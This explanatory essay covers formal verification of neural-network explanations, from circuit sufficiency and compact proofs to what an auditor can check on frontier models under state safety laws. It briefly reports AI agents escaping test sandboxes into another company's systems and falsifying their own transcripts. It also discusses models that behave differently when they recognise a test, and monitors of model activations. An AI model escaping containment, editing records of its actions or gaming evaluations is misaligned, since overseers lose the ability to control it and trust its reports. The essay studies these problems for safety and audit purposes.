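Hadad and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm with these checks on four small image models. The components were single neurons in the MNIST model and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the other three. TaxiNet is the aircraft-position task from *VeriX*. Each circuit had to match its network in a small neighbourhood of three images. In each of the three classification tasks, these images came from the same class. Hadad and colleagues compared the results with circuits found by testing only sampled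 inputs. The table gives average sizes and times.

| Data | Components in the network | Circuit size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Circuit size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The verified circuits are all robust by construction and only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling took less than a second, but on every dataset more than half of its circuits were not robust. On CIFAR-10, the verified search took about 40 seconds for each filter it tried to remove.

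The patching results follow a similar pattern.

| Data | Robust, zeros | Robust, averages | Circuit size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58% | 56% | 17.0 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 38% | 41% | 34.3 | 48 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 46% | 33% | 65.6 | 90 min |
| TaxiNet | 57% | 63% | 5.4 | 3 min |

The CIFAR-10 circuits kept 91% of the filters on average, so they explain very little. The circuits from zero and average patching were about as large. The guarantees are also narrow, since a circuit verified on three pictures of a cat may not match the network on a fourth.

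### When minimality guarantees return

Hadad and colleagues prove that sufficiency is monotone if a circuit must pass both tests at once and two conditions hold. First, the region that supplies the replacement values must include all the inputs on which the circuit is tested. Second, any mixture of component values from different inputs in that region must also occur on some single input. The deletion algorithm then returns a subset-minimal circuit.

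Taken literally, the condition on mixtures means that the theorem covers almost no network with several hidden layers. In an ordinary layered network, the values in the first layer determine those in the second. First-layer values from one photograph can therefore occur together with second-layer values from another only if both photographs give the same second-layer values. If this has to hold for every pair of inputs in the region, the second layer must be constant there.

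A stricter test would restore monotonicity. It would let each component outside the circuit vary independently over an interval that contains every value the component could compute under such patching. Adding a component to the circuit would then only remove cases from the test, because the component's computed value was already an allowed replacement. However, the test would also include combinations of values that the network never produces, so the circuit would probably have to be larger.

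With monotonicity, circuits have a duality like the one between sufficient and contrastive reasons. A blocking set is a set of components that overlaps every faithful circuit. Under monotonicity, the blocking sets are exactly the sets whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness, and the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set.

One algorithm searches for the smallest circuit by removing single components, then pairs, then triples, and recording which removals break the network. A solver then finds the smallest set that contains at least one component from every recorded group. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, so if the set is itself a faithful circuit, no smaller one exists.

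For the 31-neuron MNIST network, testing every set of up to three neurons takes at most 4,991 checks, which can run in parallel. In the experiments, some circuits from the deletion algorithm matched the lower bound, which proves they are the smallest possible if monotonicity holds. Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the full network, so the method would give a lower bound of five, even though {v1} is faithful by itself.

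### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Compact proofs use knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove claims about its behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced them with a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number that is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof consists of a record of the program's run and a general argument that the program is correct, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. The program can always try every input, which gives the exact accuracy but uses no knowledge of how the network works. A good explanation of the network should let the program skip most of that work and still return a high number.

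Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to.

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the network gets the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. These simpler sequences contain only the maximum, the last number and at most one other value, so there are far fewer of them than the 16.8 million possible sequences. More aggressive shortcuts avoid checking even these one by one.

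| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| try every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| check only the simpler sequences | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| also avoid going through all their combinations | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| the same, without a correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. The correction in the last two rows addresses a problem that also affects interval bounds: taking the worst case of each part separately ignores how the parts cancel. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10y to a score and another contributes −10y, with y between 0 and 1. The two always cancel, but a proof that takes each worst case separately must allow for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues reduced such losses by moving the average effect of a shared variable from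 one part into the other before taking worst cases.

They also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. This supports using such proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for testing the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

The approach failed when small errors accumulated. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation of the whole product works well. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation, but the proof must then cover the case where the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise". They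 suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about a mechanism. The networks, which have one hidden layer, receive two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and have to output the result of applying one after the other. Earlier researchers had proposed two different explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both had missed, and built a program that works as follows:

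1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because of its symmetry, one run covers all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
3. For each pair, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must get these right.

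The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for roughly half it guaranteed nothing. Many of the failures were networks that deviated from the explanation in identifiable ways, for example by lacking some of the neurons the explanation requires. The proofs therefore exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding.

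A program based on one of the earlier explanations gave no guarantee for any network. Patching experiments had not revealed the problem, and when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not work as the explanation described, the results pointed in the same direction as before. The researchers caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have used looser bounds than necessary.

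### Meeting the same limits again

The hardness results also apply to circuits inside a network, because questions about circuits include the earlier questions about inputs. Suppose we add a first layer of neurons that copy the input features, and allow patching only in that layer, with any possible values. A circuit that keeps the copies of the features in S, along with the rest of the network, preserves the decision on x under all such patching exactly when S is a sufficient reason. Checking a circuit against every replacement value is therefore coNP-hard.

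The search for a local circuit is NP-complete rather than Σ2P-complete only because the replacement values are fixed in advance. Baseline masking made the search for sufficient features easier in the same way. Fixing the values also makes the result weaker, since it describes a single patched run.

Looking inside a particular network can reveal structure that makes it easier to verify. The compact proofs reduce the computation needed, but this does not contradict the hardness results, which concern every possible network. The programs never overstate a network's accuracy, whatever its weights, but they may guarantee almost nothing if the network lacks the expected structure. The networks in both studies were small enough to check by trying every input.

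## What an auditor of a frontier model can verify

Nobody can test a frontier language model on every input. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Any subset of a prompt's tokens could be a sufficient reason, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 subsets, or about 10^301. If an explanation leaves 100 tokens free and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, there are 10^500 ways to fill them in, compared with about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of MNIST size.

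Frontier models are also much larger than any network that verifiers have handled. De Palma and colleagues worked with networks of up to about 230,000 ReLUs, and at that size they could not prove their explanations minimal. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 4.7 million comparable neurons and uses all of them again for every token. For a 1,000-token prompt, a verifier would have to bound about 4.7 billion neuron values, about 20,000 times as many as in De Palma and colleagues' largest network. Their method keeps every feature that the verifier cannot decide, so on a frontier model it would presumably return the whole prompt.

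### What has to be settled first

Suppose someone gives a model a 1,000-token prompt, 15 tokens of which ask for a program that steals saved passwords from other people's computers. The model refuses, and the developer tells an auditor that those 15 tokens were sufficient for the refusal. This claim has no definite meaning until the developer specifies the output and the permitted replacements for the other 985 tokens.

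The simplest output for an auditor to choose is the next token. The most probable next token depends only on the prompt, but deployed models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. A refusal is closer to what the auditor cares about, but it can be worded in thousands of ways. Someone has to supply a rule or a second model that recognises refusals, and any guarantee then covers the model and the recogniser together. The output could also be an action, such as an agent deleting a file after fifty steps. The input then includes everything that websites and other programs sent the agent along the way.

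The features can be larger than single tokens. Dividing the prompt into 20 passages leaves only about a million subsets to consider, although the passages can still be rewritten in as many ways as before.

Each choice of replacements gives a different claim:

- If a mask token replaces each of the 985 tokens, one run of the model settles the question.
- If any token may appear in any free position, the claim is about exact sufficiency, and most of the completions are gibberish.
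- If a second language model writes plausible text around the 15 tokens, the claim is about δ-sufficiency, and it depends on that second model.
- If the surrounding text may also be longer or shorter, the input no longer has a fixed number of features.

### Formal results on text

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, computed provably sufficient sets of words for networks that classify texts by sentiment, using texts of at most 100 words from film reviews and tweets. A network represents each word by a list of numbers called its embedding, and the guarantee covers any bounded change to the embeddings of the words left out. The method looks for the explanation that minimizes a quantity the user chooses, such as the number of words.

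The user can also require the explanation to include or exclude particular words, which La Malfa and colleagues use to detect bias. For instance, if every sufficient set includes a person's name, then changing only the name's embedding, within the permitted bounds, can flip the prediction.

The weakness is the same as for small balls around images. Only a limited number of points in the embedding space correspond to real words, so a small region around "good" might contain a few near-synonyms or no other word. A proof for that region does not cover replacing "good" with "bad".

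In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders that read a text and answer yes or no. They ask how hard it is to determine whether any text makes a given encoder answer yes. If texts can have any length, such a text exists exactly when the empty set is not sufficient for the answer no. For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve it for every encoder, however long it runs.

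Real models store numbers with a fixed number of bits, and Sälzer and colleagues prove that this makes the problem decidable, though still NEXPTIME-hard in some settings. NEXPTIME is like NP except that proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Because NEXPTIME is provably larger than P, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, whereas the NP-hardness results do so only if P ≠ NP. NEXPTIME is also provably larger than NP, so for some encoders the shortest text that gets a yes is too long to write down in polynomial time.

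A deployed model has a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Checking sufficiency for a fixed number of tokens is therefore a coNP problem again, and a counterexample is never longer than a prompt. In practice, the obstacle for an auditor is the 10^500 completions to check, rather than undecidability.

### Correct but useless

The claim about the 15 tokens is almost certainly false if any text may surround them. The other 985 tokens could turn the request into a quotation from a court judgment that the user wants translated into French. If the model translates the judgment, as a good model should, the 15 tokens are not sufficient for a refusal. The meaning of a sentence depends on its context, so a language model with short exact reasons for all its decisions would ignore context that matters.

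A true exact reason would have to be very long. If some 20-token instruction changes the output from any 20 positions in the prompt, even with other words in between, a sufficient reason can leave at most 19 tokens free. It must therefore contain at least 981 of the prompt's 1,000 tokens. If the instruction only works when its tokens are next to each other, the minimum falls to 50. But a set of 50 would fix every twentieth token regardless of its meaning, and nobody would learn anything from that either.

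If text can be added to the prompt, even fixing all 1,000 tokens may not guarantee the decision, in which case the decision has no sufficient reason. Weinbauer and colleagues describe this problem for "great" and "not great".

These long explanations would also look much the same for every prompt. The auditor would learn mainly that added text can change the model's output, which a single example would prove with far less computation. Restricting the replacements to plausible text allows shorter explanations but excludes the unusual inputs an attacker would try.

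Exact reasons are more useful for the simple programs that developers put around a model. If a filter blocks every message that contains a certain string, the presence of that string is an exact sufficient reason for the block. An agent's permission policy, like the nine-rule policy Arunkumar and colleagues used, is also small enough for exact answers.

When rules have exceptions, the difficulty of guaranteeing a decision can depend on whether it is an approval or a rejection. Li studies classifiers written as a list of approval rules and a list of exceptions to them. To certify that a rejection will stand, the auditor checks that the facts already disclosed would trigger an exception to every approval rule, which takes polynomial time. To certify that an approval will stand, the auditor has to rule out every harmful combination of later disclosures, which is coNP-complete. Both results are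 relative to the length of the lists, and translating a more compact classifier into such lists can make them exponentially long.

### Refuting takes one run

An auditor who finds the court judgment example has refuted the developer's claim. Confirming the example takes one run of the model and no access to its weights, whereas a developer proving a true claim would have to rule out a counterexample among all the other ways to fill the 985 positions.

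Finding a counterexample can still be difficult. The methods that people and AI agents already use to find prompts that get around a model's refusals also work for finding counterexamples. If they find none, the result is hard to interpret because it depends on how good the search was. The attack on the self-explaining image networks had the same problem.

The asymmetry also gives developers a reason to be vague. No counterexample can refute "The model refused because the request was harmful", because it specifies neither a set of tokens nor the permitted replacements. A claim such as "These 15 tokens force a refusal in any 1,000-token prompt" is probably false, but an auditor can test it by looking for a prompt that contains those tokens and that the model doesn't refuse.

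Testing an explanation requires at least being able to run the model, which outside investigators cannot always do. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke out of their isolated test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators' evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote, and that they could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not rerun an episode with part of the input changed, which is the most basic test of an explanation.

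The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to edit them, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. Henry adds that METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability".

### Comparing the claims

The claims an auditor might check differ in the access they require, in what they cost and in what they establish.

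| Claim | Access | Cost | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| these tokens are not sufficient | running the model | one run, after someone finds a counterexample | certain |
| failures are rarer than 0.1% | running the model on typical inputs | about 3,000 runs without a failure | 95% confidence, for those inputs |
| these tokens keep the output with a stated probability, to within 0.01 | running the model and a source of replacements | 18,445 runs | 95% confidence, for those replacements |
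| no small change to the other features alters the output | weights | seconds to hours per explanation, on networks far smaller than frontier models | certain, inside the region |
| no change at all to the other features alters the output | weights or rules | quick for one decision tree, exponential in the worst case for networks | certain, everywhere |

If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, the probability of 3,000 independent trials without a failure is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If one of the trials fails, the 95% upper limit rises to about 0.16%. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.8 million samples to estimate an arbitrary probability to within 0.001 because it also covers probabilities near 50%, where random variation is greatest.

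At a million conversations a day, a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. An auditor needs three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million. If the method for judging responses misses half of the failures, the auditor can conclude from 3,000 apparently clean trials only that the true rate is below 0.2%.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials. Attackers choose their inputs, so their success rate can be far higher. The model may also behave differently in tests if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind uses Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case study in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. If a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response, the 3,000 trials measure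 its behaviour on inputs that look like tests.

Checking a given explanation by sampling costs far less than finding one. On 1,000-token prompts, 3,000 runs cost $15 and 18,445 runs cost about $92. These figures assume a price of $5 per million tokens and ignore the cost of the model's answers. Running the deletion algorithm on all 1,000 tokens, with enough samples to trust every step, takes about 53 million runs and costs about $265,000. The result could still contain unnecessary tokens, because δ-sufficient reasons are not monotone. A developer can therefore use any method to propose an explanation, and the auditor can afford to test it.

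### Who bears the cost

A regulator could require developers to supply a certificate with each explanation. For an exact claim about a frontier model, the developer would then have to produce a proof that the auditor cannot. Even with more computing power than the auditor, the developer cannot search 10^500 completions, and no known method proves sufficiency for networks of this size with a feasible amount of computation. A law that required such certificates for every decision would in effect prohibit frontier models.

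Checking a certificate can also take a lot of computation. If a verifier splits a problem into a billion cases and records how it settled each one, an auditor has to check a billion cases too, which takes computing power comparable to the developer's. Interactive and cryptographic proofs avoid this because they take much less computation to check than to produce, but they require even more computation from the developer.

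Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype cryptographic system with which a developer can commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Users currently have no such assurance. A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the text on its way to the user. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each token passes through only part of the network.

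At that overhead, proving the responses in 3,000 trials would take as much computing as 210,000 to 285,000 ordinary responses. This is a lot for a chat service but modest for an annual audit. The proof shows which model answered but not why it gave that answer. It is still useful alongside sampling tests, because a developer could otherwise let the auditor test one model and give customers another.

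In such a test, the developer should commit to the model before the auditor chooses the prompts, because a developer who knew them in advance could train a model to do well on them. The auditor needs little computing power and never sees the weights.

### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

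*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess these risks and to state how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not require an audit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has similar rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, the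 developer's internal controls and the audit's methods.

None of these provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and audits requires a developer to explain a model's decisions, with or without a guarantee. The only explanations the Illinois audit report must contain are of departures from the law. The audit checks whether the developer followed its own procedures, so a developer could pass without anyone examining why its model behaves as it does.

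The Illinois auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work. The Act mentions unredacted documents but does not state whether the auditor may run the model, inspect its weights or use the developer's computers. A developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. This access is probably enough for auditing procedures, but an auditor sampling a model's behaviour 18,445 times would need to be able to run the model.

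Guarantees about explanations could still become binding under the existing rules. Developers must comply with the frameworks they write, so a company that promised in its framework to test its explanations in a stated way would have to do so, and in Illinois the auditor would check that it did. New York's regulator may also consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

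All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly guaranteed that a safeguard always works, one counterexample would prove the guarantee false. The developer might still not have violated the laws, because they exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The laws come closest to addressing a model's reasons in their definition of a critical safety incident. The definition includes a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deciding whether a model deceived its developer or made a mistake may require evidence about the model's internal computation.

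### What laboratories are doing

Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have moved away from complete explanations of their models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety. The team now judges its methods by their performance on measurable tasks. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

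Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading what models write may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore developing monitors that read a model's internal activations. The team also investigates incidents of models behaving badly, including attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey says these investigations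 often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

None of this work aims at proofs. Researchers use examples to estimate the error rate of a monitor that reads activations, and the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An outside auditor could also measure the error rate by staging incidents and counting how many the monitor catches. The result would be a statistical claim about those incidents, with the usual limits of inference from a sample.

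The formal work is still far from this practice. Hadad and colleagues verified circuits in networks with at most 72 components, and the precision bound for Merlin-Arthur classifiers covers only models trained in that game. Neither result offers a guarantee for an existing frontier model.

### Whether guarantees are necessary

Researchers in formal explanation, such as Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev, hold that an explanation without a proof can be worse than none, because people act on it. A rejected loan applicant who relied on a false explanation might spend a year fixing something that did not matter. The researchers' best evidence is that popular methods such as Anchor often fail exact tests. Their argument is strongest where exact methods work. A lender that uses a decision tree has little excuse for giving applicants an unproved explanation, since checking one takes a fraction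 of a second.

Under the same standard, the developer of a frontier model could report almost nothing, and even short explanations that a careful reader would accept would be ruled out. It seems more reasonable to require developers to state what kind of claim they are making. For example, the statement "This held in 18,445 random trials" is true and useful, and it misleads only readers who mistake it for a proof.

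Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want proofs for a different purpose, which is to show that an AI system's effects on the world will be acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. For a system that schedules a power grid, the verifier might have to prove that no line will exceed its capacity.

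This requires only a proof about each proposed schedule, not an explanation of the network, just as a verifier can confirm a greatest common divisor without knowing how a model found it. The hardness results for sufficient reasons therefore do not count directly against the approach. The first two parts are the difficult ones. Engineers can describe a power grid mathematically, but nobody has a comparable description of how a conversation affects the person reading it, and a proof based on a wrong description guarantees little. The approach looks most promising for narrow tasks with clear rules.

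Others consider statistical and behavioural evidence sufficient, or at least the best available. Regulators approve medicines based on trials, often before anyone fully understands how the drugs work. The DeepMind team's reliance on measurable tasks reflects a similar attitude. Sampling works for models of any size and takes little compute compared with training them.

The comparison with medicine is weak in two ways. A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. Attackers also search for a model's rare failures, whereas nobody searches for the one patient in a billion whom a drug would harm. Henry argues that reading a model's internal computation could help with test recognition, since that computation might differ when a model behaves well only because it is being watched. Neither sampling nor a δ-sufficient reason offers much protection against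 attackers who search for rare failures.

Whether test results are enough evidence depends on how much harm a single failure could do. If a customer service model gives a wrong answer once in 2,000 conversations, the company can correct it and apologise, so 3,000 trials without a failure may be enough. If a single failure could help someone build a biological weapon, a failure rate below 0.1% is not reassuring, and nobody can currently prove a better bound for the model itself. A developer can instead limit what the model can do, for example with a permission policy simple enough to verify exactly.
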